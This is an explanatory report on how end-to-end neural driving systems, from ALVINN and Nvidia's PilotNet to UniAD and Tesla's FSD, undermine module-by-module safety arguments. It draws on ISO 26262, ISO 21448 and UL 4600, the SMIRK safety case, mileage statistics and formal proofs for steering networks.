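# End-to-end learned driving systems and the loss of module-by-module safety verification

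## How driving software is divided into modules, and how safety is argued from them

Driving software turns measurements from cameras, radar and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. For most of the history of self-driving cars, engineers have built it as a modular stack, in which separately developed programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes defined data to the next. They have also argued for its safety module by module, writing requirements for each one and testing it against them. Tesla, the British company Wayve and others now rely wholly or largely on end-to-end networks instead. These are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples rather than following written rules, and developers train them as a whole to turn sensor data into driving. The established safety arguments depend on separate modules, which such a network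 may not have.

The software's role in safety depends on who is responsible for the driving. In driver assistance, a human must supervise at all times, even if the car steers and brakes for minutes on end. In automated driving, the system is responsible within set limits. On the widely used scale of SAE International, an engineering society, driver assistance covers Levels 1 and 2 (steering or speed at Level 1, both at Level 2) and automated driving covers Levels 3 to 5. A Level 3 system can still require a human to take over, while a Level 5 system needs no human in any traffic situation. The system's limits, called its operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it. A claim that a car is safe applies only to that domain.

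### A pedestrian at a crossing

Suppose a car with modular driving software is approaching a crossing at 50 km/h (about 14 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead.

The perception module receives camera images, radar returns and, on some cars, laser measurements of distance. It outputs a list of objects and a description of the lanes and crossings. The entry for a pedestrian contains a class, a box around her body, a position, a velocity and usually a confidence value. An engineer can check this entry directly against recorded images that people have labelled by hand, and measure the error in the pedestrian's position in centimetres.

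The prediction module receives the list of detected objects and the map, but not the images. It computes where the pedestrian may be over the next few seconds, commonly as several paths with a probability for each, such as 80% that she crosses and 20% that she stops at the kerb. Engineers can use recordings of what pedestrians did next to test whether paths rated at 80% are taken about 80% of the time.

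The planning module combines those paths with the car's own route to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. To stop five metres short of the pedestrian, the car has 35 metres to brake, which takes a steady deceleration of about 2.8 metres per second squared, far gentler than an emergency stop. Engineers can test this module without a camera or a street by typing in a pedestrian at 40 metres, then 30, then 15, and checking each time that the planned speed reaches zero early enough. The control module then converts the trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle many times a second, correcting for slope and load. Engineers can check on a test track whether the car slows as quickly as planned.

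If the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, engineers replay the log. They check whether the object list includes the pedestrian, whether the predictions include a crossing path, whether the plan includes a stop, and whether the braking matched the plan. The earliest error identifies the module to repair. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes this process, called fault localisation, as the chief advantage of the modular design, which it calls "more traceable and debuggable". The paper also gives a disadvantage of the design, which is that errors pass from one module to the next and add up. For example, if the box marking an object is half a metre out of place, every path predicted from it starts at the wrong point.

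### Separate modules, joint training and single networks

Dividing the software into modules also loses information. The object list leaves out which way the pedestrian is looking unless the designers add a field for it. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) list information loss and accumulated error among the risks of separate modules, and attribute both to training each module towards its own target. For example, a perception module can score well for detecting parked cars that don't affect the drive.

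Their paper also classifies the possible designs. They wrote that most industrial systems of the time used a separate model for each task. Some systems shared one network for extracting image features and attached a separate output branch for each task, and they placed products of Mobileye, Tesla and Nvidia in this group. Other designs combined perception, prediction and planning with the shared goal of planning well, and varied in how many intermediate tasks they included. The most integrated designs used a single network to produce a trajectory directly from sensor data.

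UniAD, built by Hu and colleagues, is the best-known early example of jointly trained modules, which are separate networks that keep readable outputs but train together towards one driving goal. The UniAD paper won the best-paper award at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats the system as a conceptual turning point.

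In UniAD, images from several cameras first become a single feature map of the scene as seen from above. A tracking module gives each road user a query, which is a vector of learned numbers that stands for that road user from frame to frame until it disappears. The pedestrian has one, and so does the car itself. A mapping module produces queries for lanes, dividers and crossings. From both sets the motion module computes several possible paths for every road user at once, and an occupancy module computes which cells of a ground grid each of them will fill at each coming moment. The planner takes the car's own query and a command (left, right or straight on) and produces a trajectory, τ̂. One last step involves no learning. While the car drives, an optimiser picks the trajectory τ with the lowest cost:

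cost(τ) = λ₁ · ‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ₂ · Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ)

The left-hand term keeps τ close to the network's proposal. In the other term, Ôₜ is the predicted occupancy at time t, and D grows as the car's position τₜ nears an occupied cell. The two λ values set the balance between the terms. On recorded drives, this step cut the share of plans that would have hit something within three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, and moved the plans slightly further from the human driver's path.

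Hu and colleagues trained tracking and mapping alone for six passes through the data, then trained everything together for twenty, so that errors in the final plan could be used to correct the earlier modules too. They compared three designs on the same recordings. Averaged over the planning horizon, the collision rate was 0.94% for a shared network with separate branches, 0.77% for a planner with no intermediate tasks and 0.43% for the full system, UniAD. None of the three was a stack of separately built modules, so the comparison cannot show whether joint training beats the older design. The evaluation was also open-loop, meaning that the software's output never changed what happened next in the recording. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that UniAD had no closed-loop test, in which a system must handle the consequences of its own steering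 errors.

Engineers can decode boxes, lanes and predicted paths from UniAD much as they would read them in a modular stack, but UniAD's planner receives queries and the feature map, and the decoded boxes are a by-product. Hu and colleagues show a case in which the tracking output lacks an object and the planned trajectory is still reasonable. They count this as a strength of the design, since later modules can recover from earlier mistakes. However, an engineer who finds an object missing from the logged list can no longer conclude that the planner lacked information about it.

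A single end-to-end network takes in images and outputs a trajectory, or a steering and speed command. A pedestrian in the images has some effect on the network's intermediate values, but the network isn't designed to produce a list of detected objects that could be checked for her.

### The three standards

Engineers justify a vehicle's safety with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) explains that "safe" in road vehicles means free of unreasonable risk, so the argument concerns the risk that remains and does not claim that risk is zero. Many teams draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical format. They split the top claim into narrower claims until each one ends in a piece of evidence, such as a test report, and they note the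 conditions under which the top claim holds. Some branches rely on features of the vehicle, and others on how the company developed and assessed it.

A safety argument built from parts is divided along the same lines as the software. For example, the claim that the car brakes for pedestrians rests on the claims that perception detects them, that planning stops the car for whatever perception detects, that the brakes follow the plan, and that the data passed between modules includes what the next module needs. Three standards shape how companies build such an argument for a car.

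ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means protection against harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Under the first edition of its part on the concept phase, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), engineers first define the item under study, then analyse its hazards and rate their risk, and then write a functional safety concept. They rate each hazardous event for severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how likely the driver is to avert the harm). Together these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A, the lowest, to D. Every requirement derived from the hazard inherits this level, and higher levels require stricter methods of design and testing.

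From there the work follows a V-shaped sequence. Engineers first break system requirements down into requirements for components and then for units, the smallest pieces of software that can run alone. They then work back up, testing each unit, then the assembled components, then the vehicle, each against the requirements written at the same level. The current edition of the software part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* dates from 2018, and a draft of the third edition had reached ISO's members by mid-2026.

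ISO 26262 defines controllability through the "timely reactions of the driver" (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*), but at Levels 4 and 5 no driver takes part. Shinde and colleagues propose measuring two substitutes: whether the vehicle can hand over to a fallback system before a fault becomes dangerous, and whether people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

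A car can also cause harm when nothing has broken. For example, a detector can miss a pedestrian in dark clothes against a low sun even though the camera works and the code has no bug. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse by the driver. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the standard's central method, which sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or harmless. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers look for the conditions that trigger the failure, change the design (by improving a sensor, adding a second one or narrowing the function) and test again. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they can only search through simulation and road testing, reclassifying each one they find as known, until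 they judge the chance of meeting another to be small enough.

According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), neither standard is enough for Levels 3 to 5, and the paper uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap. UL 4600 comes from an American standards organisation. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case built from explicit claims and gives long lists of topics for it to address. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who worked with UL on the text, described it in a UL press release as requirements and lessons learned that inform what a safety case contains. Loba and colleagues note that the standard gives criteria for judging a safety case but no procedure for making one, so each company decides how to construct its argument. The third edition added trucks, as UL Standards &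 Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports, but the standard still covers only products that operate without human supervision, which excludes driver assistance.

### One requirement from hazard to test

Manufacturers rarely publish a whole safety case, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. SMIRK is Level 1 driver assistance, and its operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

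The braking system's modules are simpler than those of a full driving stack. Radar detects an object, and a short program computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object hold their course and speed. If the result is under four seconds, the system sends the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector, which is a neural network. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The brake component commands full braking only if the detection passes these checks. The system uses the time-to-collision formula in place of a prediction module and a fixed rule in place of a planner.

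The hazard analysis identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very severe, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake hard for no reason, which can kill too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The top requirement addresses both hazards by stating that the system shall begin emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues turned the "if" into a requirement that the recognition component identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision falls below four seconds, and the "only if" into a requirement to reject input unlike its training data. They then set numerical targets for the component.

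| Requirement | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, 13 with another object | Braked in all 25 and in none of the 13 |
| Identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | Images kept back from training | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | Same images | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | Same images | 0.015% |
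| Place the pedestrian within 50 cm | Same images | Largest error 12.8 cm |

Traceability is the ability to follow such a requirement to the part of the design that implements it and the test that checks it. Borg and colleagues kept a matrix for part of this chain, linking the component's requirements to the requirements on its data. For example, the 50 cm target requires images that cover distances from 10 to 100 metres and labelled boxes that fit the pedestrian closely. If someone later tightens the target to 30 cm, the matrix shows which data to re-examine.

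The tests form the right-hand side of the V. Unit tests cover the ordinary code. A test of the time-to-collision program might enter an object 30 metres away, closing at 10 metres per second, and check that the program returns three seconds. Borg and colleagues considered ISO 26262 insufficient for a learned component, so they tested the recognition component using AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network ran it on more than 200,000 images showing figures absent from the training data, including a child. To test the whole system, the team reduced 2,430 combinations of position, speed, angle and appearance to 25 scenarios that together still contain every pair of values.

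The results also illustrate fault localisation. The pedestrian detector alone had a false detection rate of 0.21%, twice the limit. Roughly half of the false detections involved pyramids, one of the shapes included to provoke mistakes, and the rest were children whose bounding boxes fitted badly. The anomaly detector rejected every pyramid and reduced the rate to 0.015%. It also rejected some real pedestrians, which raised the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still inside the limit. The team could measure both effects because the two networks have separate outputs.

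In two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car braked but still hit the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second; in the other, she started only 15 metres away. According to the log, braking began in all 25 runs at the moment the time to collision first fell below four seconds. The requirement to begin braking was therefore met, and neither the detector nor the brake command was late. No improvement to the detector would have prevented either collision. The remaining options are of the kind ISO 21448 describes, which are to accept the residual risk or to change the function or the conditions of its use, for instance by lowering the top speed.

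## Nvidia's 2016 steering network and the limits of ISO 26262

SMIRK's developers could check its pedestrian detector and braking rule separately, but the network that the chipmaker Nvidia used to steer a car on public roads in 2016 has no such parts. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) wanted to avoid recognising features that people had chosen in advance, such as lane markings and other cars, and writing rules about them.

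### From camera image to steering command

The network takes images from one camera behind the windscreen and outputs a single number, 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the turn the car should make. Bojarski and colleagues used 1/r because r becomes infinite on a straight road, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive). The network has no output for speed or braking, so it cannot stop the car for a pedestrian.

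Nvidia's 2016 steering network has nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters. The first layer rescales the pixel values, and the next five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The designers meant the convolutional layers to extract useful features and the last three layers to act as the steering controller. But training adjusts all the parameters together, and Bojarski and colleagues note that nobody can cleanly separate the part that extracts features from the part that steers. Nvidia's follow-up paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), repeats the point and calls the network PilotNet.

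By March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of human driving, mostly in New Jersey, by day and night and in sun, fog, rain and snow. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in one lane, and paired each image with the driver's steering at that moment. Training reduced the squared difference between the network's steering and the driver's. Good driving contains few examples of recovering from a mistake, so the team added images showing the car off-centre or at an angle to the road. Some came from two extra cameras, and the team made the others in software by warping real images as if the ground were flat. They paired each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

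The network was first tested in a closed-loop simulator, which shifted recorded video to match its steering and counted an intervention whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. In road tests, the network then steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive from Nvidia's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another. It also covered ten miles of a divided highway with no intervention. The simulator tests counted each intervention as six seconds. If interventions on the drive to Atlantic Highlands took as long, 98% corresponds to about one every five minutes.

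The approach was already 27 years old in 2016. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network had 1,217 inputs, nearly all from a coarse camera image and a laser range finder, 29 intermediate units, and 46 outputs, 45 of which represented directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. Training took half an hour, while his colleagues had spent many months writing and tuning conventional image-processing code to reach a similar standard.

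Pomerleau also examined what the intermediate units had learned. When all the training roads had the same width, a typical unit responded to a whole road at one, two or three positions in the image. When the widths varied, a typical unit responded only to the road's left edge, and other units responded to the right edge. The same design, trained for the same task on different images, had divided the work among its units differently. Pomerleau considered this an advantage because the network adapts to its conditions, but it leaves safety engineers with no fixed part to which they can attach a requirement.

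Nvidia's team also examined what the network's first two layers responded to. The layers picked out the edges of an unpaved road, although nobody had labelled road edges in the training data, and produced mostly noise when shown a forest. This is evidence that the network had learned something sensible, but it doesn't give engineers a pass/fail criterion to test against. Bojarski and colleagues end their paper by saying that more work is needed, including finding methods to verify the network's robustness.

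### ISO 26262 and learned components

A year later, in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) assessed which of the 75 techniques in the software part of the standard engineers could use on a learned component. Of the 75 techniques, 34 apply to software units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. About 40% of the 34 unit-level techniques did not apply to a learned component. Many of the others worked unchanged, including a good share of those the standard highly recommends, but these were mostly for the lower integrity levels, where the risk is lower.

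*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) extended the analysis to every requirement in the software part of ISO 26262. The conclusions of this paper and the earlier one include the following.

| Method in ISO 26262 | Use on a learned component |
|---|---|
| Tests at boundary values, tests based on guessing likely errors | Possible, because the tester needs only inputs and outputs |
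| Fault injection | Possible, for instance by changing weights at random |
| Tests against requirements | Possible only as far as someone can write the requirements down |
| Walk-through and inspection by colleagues | Possible only if people can interpret the model |
| Measuring which statements and branches the tests have run | Needs a substitute, such as the share of neurons activated |
| Rules on variable names, pointers and recursion | None, because the model has no source code of this kind |

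Salay and Czarnecki trace most of the failures to two causes. The component has no complete specification, and people can't read the trained model. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can state in full what each component should do and check every refinement against that statement. A training set can't replace the specification because it covers only the examples in it, while a specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of.

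Salay and Czarnecki then estimated how much each cause matters, weighting every method by how strongly ISO 26262 recommends it. Verification methods check a design or its code against the level above. If people can read a component but it has no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. If it has a specification but no readable structure, nearly all of the testing methods remain usable but only a quarter of the verification methods do. They did not score a component that lacks both, and they excluded end-to-end driving from their study. Nvidia's network lacks both, so by their estimates at most a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can apply to it.

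In their 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues discuss end-to-end driving, using Nvidia's network as their example. They argue that the unit level of the standard "no longer exists" in such a system, since no part has a function that engineers could develop and check separately. Researchers might find groups of neurons that seem to detect lanes, but that structure is a by-product of training, and retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. ALVINN's intermediate units had already shown this on a small scale. Salay and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that end-to-end training can, in some cases, need exponentially more data than a system with a programmed architecture. They recommend that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside components.

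Learned components also fit poorly with the kind of evidence ISO 26262 accepts. The standard sets no tolerable failure rate for software, though it allows for some hardware failures because random breakdowns are unavoidable. It relies on a rigorous development process to make software errors rare enough, and it treats a failed test as an error that someone must assess. But a learned component normally fails some of its tests even after careful development. If a developer can't use most of the methods that demonstrate rigour, the obvious alternative is to measure how often the whole car fails.

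### The mileage needed to replace the argument from parts

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for small F is very close to e^(−Fn). The 95% upper bound on F is the rate at which a clean record of that length would turn up only 5% of the time:

e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so F = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

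If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean record would have been less than one in twenty. The same rule works for hours or trips. Nvidia's ten highway miles without an intervention are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 interventions per mile, or one every 3.3 miles.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has a death rate no higher than this, a developer needs n = 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance is inversely proportional to the human death rate, which changes from year to year. A rate of 1.2 would require 250 million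 miles, and a rate of 1.0 would require 300 million.

These figures assume no deaths during the test. A single death raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a developer who wants to estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bound it, would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

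Less severe events are easier to measure. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a developer needs about four million injury-free miles to show that its cars match that rate. But Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish a car's safety with respect to deaths or injuries before it goes on sale, and that developers need other methods.

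Building the system from redundant parts is one such method, and on paper it saves an enormous amount of testing. Take a target of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and a car with two channels, each of which can keep it safe alone. If each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10,000 × 10,000 hours, which meets the target. By the 3/n rule each channel needs 30,000 failure-free test hours. A hundred cars testing both channels side by side would finish in under two weeks. A single system held to the same target needs 300 million hours, or about 340 years with those cars. (Confidence that both channel bounds hold at once is nearer 90% than 95%, a small price by comparison.)

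The reduction in test hours depends entirely on the two channels failing independently. If one in a hundred of the first channel's failures coincides with a failure of the second, the pair fails once in a million hours, which is a hundred times too often. The two 30,000-hour tests would almost certainly not reveal this. To observe directly that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to run the pair for 300 million hours, which is the test they were trying to avoid.

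Developers must therefore use the design to argue that the channels fail independently. Salay and Czarnecki name two ways to make learned channels differ, using different kinds of model and using different training data. Neither guarantees that the failures are unrelated. Two different kinds of network can both have been trained on few examples of wheelchair users, and low sun can blind two cameras at once. A rare and confusing scene is likely to be hard for both channels for the same reason.

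Not every modular stack gets this saving. Perception, prediction and planning work in sequence, so an unrecovered failure in any one of them can cause a crash, and their failure rates add instead of multiplying. Separate modules do let engineers run thousands of tests with typed-in inputs on the planner in an afternoon and check the object list against a second sensor. A team with a single network can still build a second channel beside it, such as a runtime checker that tests each proposed action, but has no intermediate object list to check.

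### Retraining

The 3/n rule also holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. Strigini (2025) states this condition in connection with the RAND report, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Developers of learned driving software change it constantly, and strictly speaking the mile count restarts at zero with each new version.

A fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night covers about 1.8 million miles in a month. If its developer releases a new network every month, and a version causes no deaths, the developer can conclude only that its death rate is below about 160 per 100 million miles, roughly 150 times the human rate. The developer would need about 15,000 cars driving around the clock to collect 275 million miles before the next release.

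In a modular stack, some earlier safety evidence remains valid after a change. If engineers retrain the pedestrian detector, they must test the detector and the complete car again, but the planner's tests with manually entered pedestrians still hold as long as the new detector's errors stay within the limits those tests assumed. A network trained as a whole has no boundary between detector and planner. Salay and colleagues add that retraining on the same data can produce a network with a very different structure but similar behavior, which they give as one reason engineers find it hard to reuse earlier safety assessments.

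Strict resetting is probably too pessimistic. A new version usually drives much like the old one, and developers can rerun every stored test on it, so the earlier miles must provide some evidence of its safety. But the 3/n rule can't quantify that evidence, and retraining may introduce faults in rare situations that the stored tests don't include.

### Formal proof for small steering networks

Unlike a road test, a formal proof can cover situations in which nobody has driven. The engineer defines a set of inputs mathematically, and a program calculates from the network's weights what the output can be for every input in the set. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, September 2026) applied this method to four end-to-end steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons. The calculation takes more computing as the network grows, so the researchers trained these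 four to imitate larger networks of about 107,000 neurons each, in the same class as Nvidia's 2016 design. They did not verify the larger networks.

All the driving took place in CARLA, an open-source simulator, on a highway and on an urban arterial road. The car had one camera and held a constant 20 miles per hour, and the network controlled only the steering. For each road, the team trained one network only in clear conditions and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

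To define a set of foggy images, they captured a clear image and a foggy image from exactly the same position and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

At s = 0.4, for example, the image is 40% of the way from clear to foggy. The set contains every blend but has only one unknown, s, instead of thousands of independent pixels. The program then passes the whole range of images through the network layer by layer, replacing each neuron's response with straight lines that lie above and below it. The result is an interval that contains every steering value the network could produce for any blend, though it may be wider than the true range. To keep the interval narrow, the team split the range of s into 16 slices and bounded each separately.

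They tried to prove that fog, darkness or low sun would not shift the steering, averaged along the route, by more than 0.84 degrees from the same network's steering in clear conditions. They derived this limit from the width of the lane, which leaves the car 67 centimetres to spare on each side. A constant error of 0.84 degrees would use up that margin in 1.85 seconds, a period they had fitted to the laps on which cars began to leave the highway lane.

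On the highway, the proofs matched the simulated driving in all six cases that compared a degraded view with a clear one. The program certified the four combinations of network and condition that stayed in lane and rejected the two that did not. On the arterial road, it rejected the clear-trained network in fog, at night and in low sun, and that network left its lane in all three. It also rejected the other network in fog and at night, although that network had stayed in its lane in both. Ghalan and colleagues explain that the proof allows the fog to vary from one position to the next in whatever pattern pushes the steering furthest to one side, while each simulated lap had uniform fog. Testing even ten fog strengths at each of the 133 positions they sampled on the arterial would mean simulating 10¹³³ combinations. The proof calculation took minutes on one graphics processor.

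One of Ghalan and colleagues' results is less convincing than they suggest. In full-strength fog on the arterial, the clear-trained network's average steering shift was only 69% of the limit, yet the car left its lane on every lap. The calculated shift was just over the limit at 41% strength, which they present as a failure hidden between the test cases. But that can't explain the failed laps, which took place in full-strength fog. The average shift doesn't seem to reflect whatever went wrong at full strength, perhaps because errors to the left and right cancel out.

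The guarantee is also narrow. It compares the network with its own clear-weather steering, so a network that steers badly in clear weather can still pass. It doesn't cover speed, other road users or the arterial's two intersections, which the team excluded. A blend of two images only approximates thinner fog, and the team left out rain because CARLA renders it with random variation. The largest network they verified is about the size of the 2016 design, whereas *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) already described networks with hundreds of millions of weights. Ghalan and colleagues propose the method as a complement to simulation and say it can supply one part of a safety case.

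Larger computers might extend such proofs to larger networks, but the proofs would still need definitions that don't exist. For example, proving that a car brakes for pedestrians requires defining the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to do that, and the problem existed before end-to-end driving.

### Learned perception in modular stacks

Modular stacks used neural networks for perception long before companies replaced the rest of the software with them. This is the main objection to the claim that end-to-end driving broke a working safety argument. If nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like, the claim that "perception detects pedestrians" was never verified in the way ISO 26262 calls for.

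Salay and colleagues take up an earlier suggestion that perceiving categories such as pedestrians may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people recognise them partly from examples and not only by rules. The 2018 paper gives the example of a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, which is almost certainly a pedestrian, although a rule requiring all of these would exclude someone in a wheelchair. Requiring a pedestrian to be under eight feet tall is reasonable, but many other objects also meet that requirement. The 2019 review by Borg and colleagues reports on workshops with automotive experts in Sweden, who discussed neural networks for perception only. It concludes that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks), and that source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing don't apply to them. The 40% of unit-level techniques that Salay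 and colleagues found inapplicable also concerned learned components inside a conventional architecture.

The objection is right about specification, but the safety case for a modular car already relied on measured error rates at its most important step. SMIRK's safety case also relied on them, and no one proved how the system would handle pedestrians outside its test images.

The objection is weaker on what engineers can do about the gap, because a learned detector in a modular stack still has an output with an agreed meaning. Engineers can measure its errors, reject implausible outputs such as a pedestrian three metres tall, and test the planner with errors of the size they measured. They can also write ordinary code for part of the task. Salay and Czarnecki point out that "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can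 have one, and engineers can program it using radar or laser sensors. If the car only needs to avoid hitting things, this programmed detector can back up the learned one. Engineers can still apply the full list of ISO 26262 methods to any conventional planning and control code.

Some partial requirements can still be applied to an end-to-end network. Salay and Czarnecki describe rules for how an output should change when the input changes in a known way. Nvidia's altered training images follow one such rule. If the view shifts to the right of the lane centre, the steering should shift to the left. Engineers could check a finished network against that rule on as many images as they like, without labelling any of them. However, the rule covers only lane keeping and doesn't show whether the network has detected a pedestrian. A check on the steering output can't show this either, unless it has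 its own means of detecting people.

The two designs therefore differ in how much of the system lacks a complete specification. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that an oversized learned component raises the same problems as an end-to-end system, and that at the extreme an architecture may consist of a single component. With a learned detector, one module lacks a complete specification, but engineers can still test the modules around it. In Nvidia's network, everything between the camera image and the steering command lacks one, and engineers can measure errors only in the steering itself.

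## Tesla's replacement of its driving code with a network

Nvidia's experimental network only steered. In early 2024, Tesla began sending its customers a network that also controls speed, chooses lanes and handles intersections. It runs Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla classes as Level 2 driver assistance, so the human driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law. Before the change, neural networks did much of FSD's perception, but programmers wrote the rules that decided what the car should do.

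### Version 12 and its successors

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated an unfinished build of FSD version 12 in a live video in August 2023. InsideEVs reported his claim that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 "basically none of that". He said, for example, that version 12 lacked version 11's code for indicating that the car was at a roundabout. The Model S in the video still waited at a roundabout for two approaching cars and drove on when it was clear.

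Tesla could no longer correct mistakes by editing rules. Musk said that when version 12 made a bad decision, Tesla would train it on more video of good drivers in that situation. According to the fan site Tesla Oracle, the software that selects these clips combines AI with ordinary code. People at Tesla therefore still decide how the car should drive, largely by choosing examples.

Tesla made a narrower claim than Musk's in the release notes, which Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* reproduced. It described "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips", but only for city streets. Fortune (2025) reported that the cars kept using hand-written rules on motorways until the end of September 2024. Until then, a car switched from one kind of software to the other when it joined a motorway. Version 13, released at the end of 2024,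 added reversing, parking and pulling out of a parking space. Version 14 followed in October 2025 and moved the handling of blocked roads and detours into the network.

### The intermediate outputs that survive

Tesla's most detailed public description of the design is *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk that Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, gave to a computer-vision workshop in October 2025. According to Elluswamy (2025), one large network receives raw video from seven or eight cameras, together with the route, the car's speed and other data about its motion. Thirty seconds of this input can amount to about two billion tokens, the small pieces into which the network divides its data. The network must reduce these to about two, which give the next steering and acceleration commands. It no longer has an explicit step for perceiving vehicles or road boundaries.

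The same network can still produce readable outputs when engineers request them. Elluswamy listed objects, traffic lights, signs, road boundaries, a three-dimensional map of occupied space, and plain-language answers about why the car acted a certain way. The network can also build a model of the scene that engineers can rotate on a screen to check, for example, whether the car is keeping clear of an obstacle. Tesla trains the network to produce some of these outputs while it learns to drive, because learning to predict them can improve its driving. But Elluswamy called them auxiliary and said that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions".

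This makes Tesla's software an end-to-end network. It is more integrated than UniAD, which uses its readable occupancy predictions to adjust the planned path, whereas in Elluswamy's account Tesla's steering command doesn't depend on any readable output. He also described no separate component that could block a command, though the cars may still have one.

Elluswamy said the auxiliary outputs give "some guarantees" about the safety of the whole system, but they are better described as evidence. Suppose a car drives through a red light and the logged traffic-light output is "red". The network had information about the red light, but engineers couldn't tell from the log why it did not affect the steering and acceleration. If the output is "green", the same misreading may have caused the driving error, or the two errors may have had separate causes. Engineers could measure how often the output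 and the driving agree over many thousands of intersections, but Elluswamy gave no such figures.

### Tesla's reasons for the change

Elluswamy acknowledged that Tesla's earlier modular software was "so much easier to debug". He said Tesla abandoned it mainly because programmers could not write down what people want from a driver. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard. The right choice depends on the speed and the situation, and braking too early is annoying. He showed a clip of a car on a two-way road steering into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to splashing through the puddle and another to entering the oncoming lane, whereas a person can see that the road ahead is empty and that going around is fine. In another clip, the car waited for the last of several chickens to cross, and in a third, it reversed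 and drove around some geese that were staying put.

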